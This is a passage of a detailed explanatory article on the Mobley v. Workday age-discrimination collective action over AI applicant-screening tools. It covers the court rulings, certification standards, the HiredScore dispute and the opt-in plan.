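# Mobley v. Workday: the nationwide age-discrimination collective certified in 2025

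## What is the lawsuit about, and how does a collective action for age discrimination work?

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* is a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco over whether software that helps employers sort job applications unlawfully disadvantages some applicants. Derek Mobley, a job seeker, filed it in February 2023 against Workday, which sells human-resources and finance software. The largest part of the case is based on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), the US federal law protecting workers aged 40 and over. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a nationwide collective action, a joint lawsuit that binds only those who choose to join. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and Lin is due to hear Workday's motion to break up the collective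 on 9 March 2027. The lawsuit also includes claims about race, sex and disability, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen notes. As of 6 December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Mobley, Workday and the rejections

Mobley, born in 1974, earned a finance degree in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and has since worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Weber (2025) reported in *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots* that he applied for more than 100 jobs during a period of unemployment from 2017 to 2019 and for a few years afterwards. The employers all used Workday, and he got none of the jobs.

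*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) summarizes Mobley's account of how he applied for jobs. He would find a posting on a site such as LinkedIn, click through to a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and upload his résumé. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He would then receive a rejection email. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a technical consultant job whose requirements, he alleges, mirrored those of the contract job he already held there.

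Mobley became suspicious because of the hour at which some of these emails arrived. "I knew it had to be automated," he said in an interview carried by The Japan Times (2023). In the example that recurs in the court papers, he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. on 29 January 2022 and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., according to *Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification* (Mobley, 2025).

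The rejection email arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after the application, which is decent evidence that a machine sent it but weaker evidence that AI made the choice. In its 2025 brief against certification, Workday explained that an employer can set its own rule, such as rejecting everyone unwilling to relocate, and have the software send the email immediately or later. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, suggests that the 1:50 a.m. email may reflect an employer's "knockout" criteria, the minimum requirements that end an application automatically. Only evidence about that employer's settings could show whether it did.

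One man's job search became a national case because so many employers use Workday. The company says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Mobley cites figures showing that Workday accounted for nearly 22% of US job openings in May 2023, and a projection that it would screen 266 million applications that year. An applicant whom one employer treats unfairly can usually try another, but Mobley essentially alleges that many employers share the same skewed tool, so the applicant meets the same problem each time.

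### The tools in dispute

Candidate Skills Match (CSM), one of two features that dominated the early argument, grades how well an applicant's skills fit a job posting. Lin quoted Workday's description of it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). If the employer chooses to switch CSM on, the AI extracts skills from the posting and from the application or résumé, compares them, and reports one of six results to the employer: "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Age is not an input in this description, so any age effect would have to arise indirectly, for instance through differences in how older and younger applicants present their skills, or through what the model learned about which skills match.

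The parties do not even agree on what the other feature, the Workday Assessment Connector, is. Mobley alleges that it uses machine learning to notice when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group, and then recommends such candidates less often. He also alleges that its algorithms train only on a company's existing employees, so that they tend to reproduce the workforce already there. Workday's lawyers told Lin that the Connector is merely a bridge to AI features made by third parties, though they offered no evidence for this at the time. The company's brief adds that Workday does not supply or grade the outside assessments, and that its software can only display the scores. If that is right, then whatever learning goes on happens in somebody else's product, and Mobley's claim against Workday over this feature gets much harder. (Two further features, Spotlight and Fetch, entered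 the case later.)

Workday argues more broadly that employers make every hiring decision. In its brief, it compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word, saying that customers buy the product off the shelf and operate it themselves. A human can read every application, and recruiters can ignore the AI's output. In its public statement *Trust by Design*, Workday calls the claims false and maintains that its recruiting tools are neither designed to identify protected characteristics such as age and race nor trained on them.

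Workday's assurance about its training data would be a strong answer to a charge of deliberate discrimination, but it is a less complete answer to the remaining claim, because a model can pick up age without a birthdate. Mobley's résumé gave 1995 as his graduation year and listed a long work history, and Lin found it plausible that software could infer from this that he was over 40. Whether Workday's tools make such inferences is a question of fact that the company's assurance does not resolve.

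### The July 2024 ruling

The parties first disputed whether discrimination law applied to Workday. The statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was just a software vendor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin dismissed Mobley's original complaint in January 2024 for lack of supporting facts but allowed him to amend it. The amended complaint claimed that Workday was liable as an employment agency, as an agent of employers, or as an indirect employer, meaning a firm that controls someone's access to a job with another firm.

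On 12 July 2024 Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. An employment agency "procures" workers, which she read as finding them, but Workday's software screened people who had already applied, and Mobley had found the postings himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. Mobley may ask to revive those claims if he finds proof of intent during discovery, when the parties exchange evidence.

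The case continued because the court allowed the agent theory to go forward. The ADEA's definition of "employer" includes "any agent" of a covered employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held third parties liable when employers delegated traditional functions such as hiring to them. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to its software the work of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

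Workday objected that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this too late. She also found it unpersuasive, because *Miller* concerned individual employees with limited resources and did not address outside companies. She asked Workday's counsel about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers using it. It seemed to her that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination. Her argument is good, but it is a trial judge's reading of the statute, and the Ninth Circuit had not yet considered outside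 agents like Workday when she wrote.

Lin limited the theory with a comparison to a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and reject everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the provider of the email service used to send the rejections. According to Mobley's allegations, Workday's software does take part, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others instead of "implementing in a rote way" the employer's criteria.

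Much of Workday's defence is an attempt to show that its software is only a tool employers use, like a spreadsheet. Candidate Skills Match (CSM) is hard to classify this way because the employer writes the job posting and chooses to turn the feature on, but the model determines how well each applicant matches it.

### What Mobley has to prove

The surviving theory is disparate impact, under which a plaintiff can show discrimination through a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proving intent.

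1. There is a significant disparate impact on a protected group.
2. A specific employment practice or selection criterion is at issue.
3. That practice or criterion causes the disparity.

At the dismissal stage, a judge takes the complaint's facts as true and asks only whether the claim is plausible. Lin accepted the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants as the specific practice. Workday pointed out that the tools vary from employer to employer, but she thought it plausible that they shared a discriminatory component, because employers in so many industries had rejected Mobley. For the disparity, she compared his record to a single employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him. For causation, she relied on the number and timing of the rejections, the allegation of biased training data, and published research on bias in algorithms.

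This was enough for a complaint but would be weak evidence at trial. A hundred rejections of one man do not show how younger applicants fared, and Lin acknowledged that the complaint did not identify who got the jobs instead. She also wrote of a "zero percent success rate" at Workday's initial screening, but Mobley later stated in a motion that he had no interview for "most" of the jobs, so he may have had a few. Even if a plaintiff proves all three elements, the defendant can still win under the ADEA by showing that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

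Federal courts are divided on whether job applicants like Mobley can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. At the 2024 hearing, Workday argued that only employees can, citing decisions of the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. Lin held that this argument also came too late, and added that she would reject it anyway, following *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*, a 2017 ruling from her own district.

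### How the collective procedure works

The ADEA uses the group-lawsuit procedure of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage-and-hour law, which lets workers sue on behalf of themselves and others "similarly situated". This kind of lawsuit, called a collective action, differs from an ordinary class action mainly in that it includes only opt-in plaintiffs, people who have filed written consent to join, while a class action usually includes everyone who fits the definition unless they leave.

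Congress did not define "similarly situated", so courts have had to define it. The leading authority in California is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Campbell v. City of Los Angeles* (2018). As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised it, the members must share a legal or factual issue that matters to resolving their claims, but they may differ in other respects.

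*Campbell* also endorsed the two-step process that Lin followed. The plaintiff first asks for preliminary certification, also called conditional certification. The judge applies a standard "loosely akin to a plausibility standard" and relies mainly on the complaint, sometimes with sworn declarations. Mobley supplied declarations from four other applicants over 40. One, the medical writer Jill Hughes, described automated rejections at odd hours, including 2:40 a.m. on a Sunday. Some told her that she lacked minimum requirements she believed she met.

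If the plaintiff succeeds, the only result is that possible members receive a court-approved notice explaining the case and how to join. Nobody becomes a party automatically, and the judge does not decide whether the defendant did anything wrong.

The plaintiffs face a harder test at or after the close of discovery, when the defendant can move for decertification. The judge then examines the evidence in a review that *Campbell* compared to partial summary judgment, the procedure for deciding part of a case without a trial. If the judge finds that the members are not similarly situated, the collective dissolves and each person has to proceed individually, which may well lead someone with a handful of rejections and no access to Workday's data to give up.

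Courts in some other parts of the country are stricter at the first step. Workday cited two of their decisions in opposing certification, one from the Fifth Circuit in 2021 and one from the Sixth in 2023. Both courts warned that sending notice to people who are not eligible to join amounts to soliciting lawsuits. Lin was bound by *Campbell* and did not have to follow those decisions. Mobley would probably have needed more evidence to get this far in Texas or Ohio.

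### The federal government's change of position

In June 2021, Mobley filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law. He sued after it issued a letter clearing him to do so. In April 2024 the agency filed a brief supporting him, which Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency* described as apparently its first friend-of-the-court brief on AI bias. The *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported all three of Mobley's grounds for holding Workday liable but took no position on whether his factual allegations were accurate. Lin accepted the agent theory, rejected the employment-agency theory and did not rule on the indirect-employer theory.

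A year later the government changed course. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The order applies to federal agencies and cannot amend the ADEA or overturn *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), in which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that law. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley, who has his own lawyers, can therefore still sue. Lin certified the collective about three weeks after the order.

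Private plaintiffs lose the EEOC's help. The agency has since deleted guidance on AI and hiring that it had cited in Mobley's support. How useful that help was is debatable, since the EEOC had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI even before the order, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends employers.

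## Why did the court let the collective go ahead in May 2025, despite 1.1 billion rejected applications?

Judge Lin let the collective go ahead because its members share a question that matters to all their claims, which is whether Workday's AI disadvantages applicants over 40. She thought Workday's figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications overstated the size of the group, and she held that even a very large group should get notice of the case. She applied the lenient first-stage standard, so Workday can raise many of its objections again, with evidence, when it seeks decertification.

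Mobley asked for certification on 6 February 2025 and Workday filed its opposition on 6 March, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Lin heard argument on 29 April and ruled on 16 May.

### Who is in the collective

The collective consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". That last phrase came from Mobley's lawyers and has no settled meaning, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California supplied one. An applicant falls within it if all three of these conditions hold:

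1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

An applicant whom the AI graded "low" but the employer hired anyway meets this definition. Someone rejected only under a rule the employer wrote is outside the collective, even if Workday's software sent the rejection email.

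Mobley told the court that applicants could easily work out whether they belonged to the collective. Workday replied that applicants had no way of knowing whether it had "recommended" them. Workday was surely right, because a rejection email does not show whether an AI feature was switched on or what grade the applicant received.

Lin also told the parties to negotiate which Candidate Skills Match (CSM) grades count as a denied recommendation. She thought a "low" grade could count, but did not decide whether any grade below "strong" does. The cutoff could greatly change the size of the collective, since a strict one would include people whom the software graded "good".

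The collective's start date probably comes from the deadline for filing a discrimination charge with the EEOC. In most states, including California, that deadline is 300 days after the alleged discrimination, and people who join a collective can generally rely on the first plaintiff's charge. Mobley's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) dates his original charge to 3 June 2021 and an amended one to 19 July 2021. Counting back 300 days from the amended charge gives 22 September 2020, two days before the collective's start date, while counting back from the original gives 7 August. The amended charge fits better, but neither Mobley's motion nor Lin's order explains the date or the two-day gap.

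### Did the evidence so far raise the bar?

By early 2025 the two sides had already exchanged documents and taken depositions. Workday argued that Mobley should therefore have to show more than a plaintiff who seeks certification at the start of a case, and cited trial judges in Georgia and New York who had taken this view. Workday could also point to gaps in Mobley's evidence. He had not sworn a declaration, and he testified that he had records or memories of only 20 of the jobs he had been rejected for through Workday.

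Lin refused to adopt this sliding scale. She asked how a judge should weigh conflicting evidence when perhaps 20% of discovery is complete, and what should change at 90%. She also thought a company could game the standard by holding back important documents until after certification, or by negotiating a long discovery period and then using its length to demand more proof. In her view, Workday had done the latter with the schedule it proposed.

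Other judges in the circuit had mostly done the same. *Reply in Support of Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion and Motion* (Mobley, 2025) cited a California case in which the judge kept the lenient standard although the employer had produced 13,000 pages, on top of 75,000 from a related lawsuit. Workday submitted much less to Lin: deposition excerpts, four written answers to questions and one declaration from Jamie Moore, a senior director.

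Mobley could therefore rely on his complaint and declarations from the four applicants who had joined him, and the court left the gaps in his evidence for a later stage of the case.

### Does Workday recommend anyone?

One of Workday's objections was that the collective had no members. It said its software does not recommend applicants, screen them out or predict how well they would do in a job, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation.

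Lin responded by citing Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and its written discovery answers, which described CSM as determining how well an applicant's skills match a role. She could not see how this differed from assessing applicants. Workday seemed to assume that software makes recommendations only if it can reject people without the employer's involvement, but Mobley's broader theory is that the AI participates in the decision.

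The description of CSM is much better evidence than the website, because a grade of "low" next to a candidate's name is hard to describe as anything but an assessment. The website's phrase "job recommendations" could easily mean suggesting jobs to people, which is a different service from grading applicants for an employer.

### Why the court saw a "unified policy"

People who sue together usually need to point to a single decision, policy or plan that affected them all. In an ordinary employment case, that might be a company's promotion rule. Mobley's collective spans thousands of employers, each with its own hiring practices, and Workday said it could find no case where a court had certified a collective across an unlimited number of employers.

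Lin attributed the common policy to Workday instead of the employers, and identified it as the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Whether that system disadvantages people over 40 has one answer for the whole group, because disparate impact depends on statistics across many applicants, not on what happened to any one of them.

Workday replied that its customers can turn the AI features on or off, that many never turn them on, and that those who do can ignore the results. Lin thought the collective's definition already dealt with customers who don't use the features, since it excludes anyone whose application the AI never processed. How much weight an employer gave the results did not matter to her at this stage, because the alleged harm is having to compete with an unfairly low assessment.

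Workday had a better argument based on Mobley's own allegation that some of the algorithms train only on a company's existing staff. Workday pointed out that such algorithms would behave differently at each company, and might even favour older applicants at a company whose staff are mostly over 40. It also noted that the alleged personality tests could not be common to everyone, since none of the four other plaintiffs mentioned taking one.

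Lin responded that large disparate-impact cases nearly always contain some units where the effect is weak or absent. She cited *Ellis v. Costco* (2012), a case about sex discrimination in promotions. Costco's expert wanted to analyse each region separately, and some regions showed no sign of discrimination, but the judge accepted a nationwide analysis because senior management set the promotion practices.

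The comparison with Costco is limited because Costco was one employer whose regions were parts of the same hierarchy, while Workday's customers are independent firms. A tool that learns from each firm's staff might amount to thousands of different tools. Lin's reasoning is much stronger for CSM, if the same model grades applicants everywhere, than for a feature that adapts to each customer. She accepted that Workday could later present evidence that its AI does not operate in a unified way, or that any disparity comes from employers' preferences.

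Workday and Lin both cited *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together, largely because local managers had discretion over pay and promotions. Workday quoted the Court's warning that a shared allegation of disparate impact does not make claims suitable for joint trial. Lin quoted a different passage, on how a biased test given to all applicants would raise a common question. Much of the certification dispute is about whether Workday's AI is more like such a test or more like local managers' discretion. At the pleading stage it looks like a test, but evidence that employers configure it heavily and often disregard it would make it look more like local discretion.

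### Why qualifications did not matter yet

The other four plaintiffs all admitted in depositions that they had applied for jobs whose requirements they did not fully meet. Richard Lieb, a graphic designer, said he had applied for some "just because they were there". Three of the four had received an interview or a job through Workday, including Vanessa Knight-Bell, whom Target hired. Some had left dates off their résumés to hide their age. Workday argued that such applicants had weaker claims than Mobley, who alleged a hundred rejections from jobs he was qualified for. It also argued that the collective would include people whom a single employer had turned down once.

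Workday relied on *Heath v. Google* (2016), in which a judge in the same district declined to certify a collective of all applicants over 40 regardless of qualifications, reasoning that Google would have rejected the unqualified ones anyway. Lin distinguished the case because it concerned intentional discrimination, where a plaintiff must initially prove they were qualified. Being qualified is not one of the three elements of a disparate-impact claim.

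Being denied a fair chance to compete for a job is a different injury from being denied the job. Mobley relied on *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a race-discrimination case about a written exam that employees had to pass to be promoted. The employer argued that its final promotions were fair overall. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because the law protects the opportunity to compete as well as the final result. By the same logic, an applicant whom biased software marks down is harmed even if a better candidate would have won the job.

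The analogy is good but imperfect, because failing the exam in *Teal* ended a candidate's chances, while an employer can in principle still consider an applicant with a low CSM grade. How often employers do so will probably matter a lot when the parties present evidence.

Under Lin's ruling, qualifications may still decide who can claim money, since an applicant who could not have got the job may have lost no wages. But a plaintiff seeking an order that Workday change its software needs only to have faced unequal competition and to intend to apply through Workday again. Lin suggested that a trial could first deal with liability and such an order for the group, then with damages individually.

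She also postponed a statistical problem. If the data mix qualified and unqualified applicants, a gap between age groups might reflect who applies for which jobs rather than how the AI treats them. Lin acknowledged that this could defeat Mobley's case, but she considered it a common issue, and no reason to split the collective, because it would defeat the case for everyone. Defences that apply only to particular plaintiffs, possibly including those who hid their age from the software, would have to wait for the second stage.

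### Finding the members

Workday said it could not identify the people who should receive notice because its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' personal data and it has no automated way to work out their ages. It compared the request to asking Microsoft for a list of everyone who had used the paperclip assistant in Word.

This argument weakened at the hearing. Workday's lawyers acknowledged that the company can see which customers have enabled AI features and can retrieve an applicant's CSM score with the customer's consent. The data are on Workday's systems, and the contracts make an exception for court orders. Lin thought graduation years and work histories would often indicate an applicant's age, a method the judge in *Heath* had also ordered. It would miss some people, such as those who removed these details because they feared age bias.

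The judge read *Campbell* as forbidding a court to withhold notice from a valid collective just because its members are hard to find. She told the parties to negotiate a notice plan. If a targeted list proved too difficult, notices could be posted on social media or Workday's platform instead.

### What the 1.1 billion figure measures

Workday derived its figure from a projection of 266 million applications and 24 million job offers for 2023, which Mobley had cited. That leaves 242 million applications without an offer that year, or roughly 1.1 billion over about four and a half years at that rate. Workday concluded that notice would invite "potentially hundreds of millions" of people to sue.

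The sworn evidence cited alongside the figure of 1.1 billion rejections differs slightly. Moore's declaration counted more than 1.1 billion applications *received* between 2020 and 2024, and Mobley noted that it also counted 113 million job offers. That leaves just under a billion applications without an offer, including some from before the collective's start date. The discrepancy is not large, but the rejection figure was extrapolated from one year's projection rather than counted.

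The larger problem is that the 1.1 billion figure counts rejected applications, not people. Sheilah Johnson-Rocha, who works in pharmaceuticals, reported sending about 2,000 applications in two years, most of them through Workday. Knight-Bell recalled sending 542 to four employers. Such heavy users may be unusual, but every repeat application adds to the total without adding another person.

Several filters then reduce it further. Members must have been at least 40. Their application must have gone through Workday's AI, which many of the 4,775 customers using its recruiting product in January 2025 had not enabled. The AI's result must have been something other than a recommendation. And the ADEA mostly covers jobs in the United States, whereas Workday's figure probably includes jobs abroad. (Mobley's complaint counts 2.2 million US job openings processed in May 2023, which would make about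 26 million a year, but the projection he cites is for 36 million.)

The following calculation is purely illustrative. Only the starting figure comes from the court papers, and the other inputs are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Applications without an offer | 1.1 billion received, minus 113 million offers | about 990 million applications |
| Convert to people | 20 applications each | about 50 million people |
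| Age | 35% aged 40 or over | about 17 million people |
| AI use and result | 25% had at least one unfavourable AI result | about 4 million people |

If each person sent five applications instead of 20, the estimate would be about 17 million people. The collective could still be enormous, but "hundreds of millions" is not credible for a case about US jobs, because the country has roughly 340 million people and only about half of them are 40 or over.

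Lin observed that Workday's estimate ignored the limits in the collective's definition. She made no estimate of her own and held that the number did not matter anyway. If the collective is huge, it is because Mobley has plausibly alleged that Workday discriminated against a huge number of people, and "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The opposite rule would be perverse because it would give a company more protection the more applicants its product harmed.

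### The worry about soliciting claims

Besides the collective's size, Workday objected to notifying people who cannot join it. Following the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, it argued that such notice is solicitation. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Sperling* (1989), the Supreme Court had allowed judges to supervise notice in age-discrimination collectives but warned them against soliciting claims. Workday added that adding many plaintiffs pressures a defendant to settle regardless of the merits, and that such a broad notice could scare off its customers.

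Lin read *Hoffmann-La Roche* as concerning the content of a notice, not the number of people who receive it. A neutral notice that makes clear the court has taken no position partly addresses the concern about reputation. She accepted that Workday had legitimate complaints about Mobley's draft, which referred to "violations" of the ADEA as though they were established, and ordered the parties to discuss the wording.

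But neutral wording does not remove the pressure to settle. Winning decertification years later does little for a defendant, because the notice has already gone out and some recipients may go on to sue individually.

Delay can also hurt applicants. Mobley pointed out that the time limit on a person's claim keeps running until that person files a consent form, so people with valid claims could miss the deadline if notice is withheld until the evidence is complete. The two-step procedure puts more of the risk of error on the defendant. That choice is defensible, but some other appeals courts have made a different one.

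### Stricter tests elsewhere

The federal appeals courts now disagree about what a plaintiff must show before notice goes out.

| Court | Leading case | Test before notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit (including California) | *Campbell v. City of Los Angeles* (2018) | Plausible allegations of similarity, sometimes with declarations |
| Fifth Circuit (including Texas) | *Swales v. KLLM Transport* (2021) | The judge decides whether members are similarly situated, after whatever early discovery that requires |
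| Sixth Circuit (including Ohio) | *Clark v. A&L Homecare* (2023) | A "strong likelihood" that members are similarly situated |
| Seventh Circuit (including Illinois) | *Richards v. Eli Lilly* (2025) | Evidence of a genuine factual dispute about similarity, taking account of the defendant's evidence |

*Richards* is the closest of these to Mobley's case in subject because it also alleges age discrimination, in promotions at the drug company Eli Lilly. The Seventh Circuit decided it in August 2025, after Lin's ruling, so it played no part in her reasoning.

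Under any of the three stricter tests, Moore's declaration about how differently customers use the software would have counted against Mobley. Mobley had no statistics comparing older and younger applicants, and the other plaintiffs' declarations said little about particular jobs. *Swales* would have been the hardest test, because the judge would probably have needed to learn how the AI works across employers before anyone received notice. Mobley might have met the *Richards* test, which requires a plaintiff to show evidence of a dispute over similarity but not to win that dispute at the outset.

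Workday reserved the right to challenge the two-step procedure on appeal. Its prospects in the Ninth Circuit got worse in July 2025, when that court kept the procedure in *Harrington v. Cracker Barrel*. Any change now would probably have to come from a larger panel of the same court or from the Supreme Court.

### Why the case can be nationwide

*Harrington* also limits where workers can bring a nationwide collective. Workers sued the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel in Arizona, though the company is based in Tennessee. The Ninth Circuit held that a court must have jurisdiction over the company for each opt-in plaintiff's claim. If the company is not at home in the state, people whose claims have no connection to that state cannot join. A company is normally at home where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters, and it can face claims from anywhere in the country there.

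Workday's headquarters are in Pleasanton, California, according to Mobley's complaint, so an applicant in Ohio who sought a job in Ohio can join a case in San Francisco. Neither Workday's opposition nor Lin's order discussed the issue, and *Harrington* came six weeks after her ruling. Still, the company's location is the most secure basis for the collective's nationwide scope. If Workday were based elsewhere, out-of-state applicants would need to connect their claims to California another way, perhaps by showing that Workday designed the software there.

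## Who could join, and how were the disputes over HiredScore, notice and customer lists settled?

Anyone who had applied for a job through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 while aged 40 or over could ask to join. A third-party administrator then checked whether any of the employers that person named had used Workday's AI. The parties and Judge Lin took until December 2025 to settle the procedure. Lin included the HiredScore features in the case over Workday's objection but let the company keep its customer list confidential.

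### Spotlight and Fetch

In contesting certification, the parties had argued mainly about Workday's skills-grading feature, Candidate Skills Match (CSM). Workday also sells two AI features, Spotlight and Fetch, that it acquired by buying HiredScore. The purchase closed on 29 April 2024, according to PPC Land.

Spotlight does roughly the same job as CSM but uses more information. The parties described it in a joint letter to Lin on 16 July 2025. Besides the job title and description, Spotlight uses the locations of the job and the candidate, years of experience, industry experience, and the level and subject of the candidate's education. Fetch searches an employer's current staff and unsuccessful past applicants for people who might suit a different opening.

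These differences matter to the age claim because older applicants usually find it easier to meet a minimum number of years' experience. Spotlight could therefore have a smaller age effect than CSM, or even the opposite effect, and evidence about one feature may reveal little about the other.

Fetch is hard to fit into the definition of the collective, which covers people "denied employment recommendations". An applicant whom CSM grades "low" has received a result, but someone whom Fetch does not bring up for a new opening has no grade and never applied for that opening. In May, Lin had asked how to measure the results of features other than CSM and left the parties to work it out.

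### The ruling on HiredScore

Workday wanted to limit the collective to people whom CSM had scored. It pointed out that it had bought HiredScore in 2024, after Mobley sued in February 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025). HR Dive reported that Workday also called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", which can run on any applicant-tracking software. Workday added that HiredScore's scoring algorithms differ from CSM's in important ways.

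Lin rejected Workday's position on 29 July 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (2025). She held that the HiredScore features are part of "Workday, Inc.'s job application platform", the phrase in the collective's definition. Any material differences between the algorithms could wait until Workday sought decertification. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates the ruling to 7 July in its case summary, but lists the order itself under 29 July.)

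The date Workday bought HiredScore is a weak reason to exclude everyone HiredScore assessed, because the collective also covers applications made after the purchase. It is a better reason to exclude earlier applicants. Spotlight belonged to an independent company in 2022, so Workday could argue that it is not responsible for how Spotlight scored people that year. Lin's later plan for joining the case still set no separate start date for Spotlight and Fetch.

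The definition requires a person to have applied through Workday's platform, so it excludes applicants whom Spotlight scored on a competitor's system. HiredScore's ability to run on other companies' systems is therefore less of a problem than it might seem.

Workday's objection about the algorithms is the most serious, and the July ruling only postponed a decision on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the company raised it again in November 2026, telling Lin that two different companies had built the three features and trained them on different data.

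Lin also ordered Workday to identify the customers that had enabled HiredScore's AI. By 20 August, Workday only had to propose a timeline for providing the list. Some coverage, including PPC Land's, gave that date as the deadline for the list itself, and HR Dive explained the difference in a correction to its own story. Workday could leave out a customer if it could establish definitively that the customer had received no scores and had not screened anyone with the AI.

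### Who would see the customer list

Applicants rarely know whether an employer used Workday's AI, so someone had to compare the employers they remembered with Workday's records. On 20 August the plaintiffs proposed showing applicants a list of every employer that had used Workday's services during the period and letting them pick the ones they had applied to. Workday objected that this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to its customers and could affect its "competitive positioning in the marketplace", HR Dive reported.

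The objection has some merit, even though the proposed list would not have shown which employers used AI. An employer might not want its name on a form about age discrimination. Individual customers' names are hardly secret, since applicants often see Workday's branding when they apply, but a complete list would have been much more useful to Workday's competitors, who could have used it to find sales prospects.

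On 26 August, Lin issued the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) so that the parties could respond before she decided. She accepted that disclosure could harm Workday. Applicants would type in employers' names themselves, and the administrator would check them against a confidential list of employers with AI features. Someone would have to identify employers from misspelt or abbreviated names, and Lin proposed that Workday alone pay for this extra work, since only Workday had asked for the change.

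After hearing from the parties, she kept this arrangement in the *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 28 August. Workday had to give the administrator common misspellings and abbreviations along with the list. The two sides would split the rest of the administrator's costs. Several details changed in those two days.

| Issue | Tentative ruling, 26 August | Order, 28 August |
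|---|---|---|
| Employers on the list | Those that "enabled" Workday's AI features | Those that "used" them |
| Period | From 24 September 2020, with no end date | 24 September 2020 to 9 September 2025 |
| Deadline for the list | 10 September | Seven days after the parties hire an administrator |
| Telling employers about the list | No provision | Workday may do so until 10 September, and the parties must discuss a deadline for employers to object |
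| People who had already filed consent forms | No provision | They must also complete the online form, and Lin will dismiss those the process does not find eligible |

The typing requirement protects Workday's customers but puts applicants at some disadvantage. A list would have helped them remember where they had applied, and even Mobley had lost track of most of his applications. An applicant who forgets the one employer that used the AI fails the check despite qualifying as a member.

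### From "enabled" to "used"

Lin did not explain why she replaced "enabled" with "used", and the effect of the change depends on what "used" means. If an employer switches on CSM and the software grades every applicant, but the recruiters never look at the grades, the employer has enabled the feature, but Workday could argue that the employer has not used it.

In the new wording, "used" could mean that the AI actually processed applications or that recruiters relied on the results. The first reading fits Lin's earlier rulings much better. Under it, the new wording is an improvement because it removes employers that turned a feature on but never ran it, and it matches the exception Lin had allowed in July. The second reading is narrower than the definition of the collective, which requires that the AI's result reached the employer, but not that the employer acted on it.

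The wording matters because Workday compiles the list. Whether a customer "enabled" something is fairly easy to determine from its settings, but "used" gives Workday some discretion in doubtful cases. Lin limited that discretion by ruling that Workday's list would not be "controlling" and that she would decide disputes the parties could not resolve. If discovery showed that Workday had left employers out, Workday would have to pay the administrator to check the rejected applicants again.

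These safeguards work only if someone notices an omission. In August Lin left it to the parties to discuss whether the plaintiffs' lawyers would receive the list. Without the list, the lawyers would struggle to challenge an employer's omission, and an applicant the administrator turned away would have little idea whether the decision was right.

### How one applicant would join

Anna, an imagined applicant, was 52 in 2023 when she applied through Workday to a hospital, a bank and a retailer, and all three rejected her. Under the August plan, she would go through three stages.

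In the first stage, Anna sees an advertisement on social media and opens the online form. She needs to know only that she was old enough and that she applied through Workday. She types in the three employers and answers a questionnaire. She can also allow the employers to share all their information about her applications with Workday and the plaintiffs' lawyers, for use only in this lawsuit.

**Stage 2: the administrator's check.** Anna has typed the hospital's initials, so Workday has to pay for a person to work out which hospital she means. The hospital and the retailer are not on Workday's list, but the bank is, so she may join. The plaintiffs' lawyers contact her about filing a formal consent form. If she prefers to hire another lawyer or represent herself, she receives the form with instructions for filing it. She also learns that the employers will receive her name and that Lin may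 still dismiss her later.

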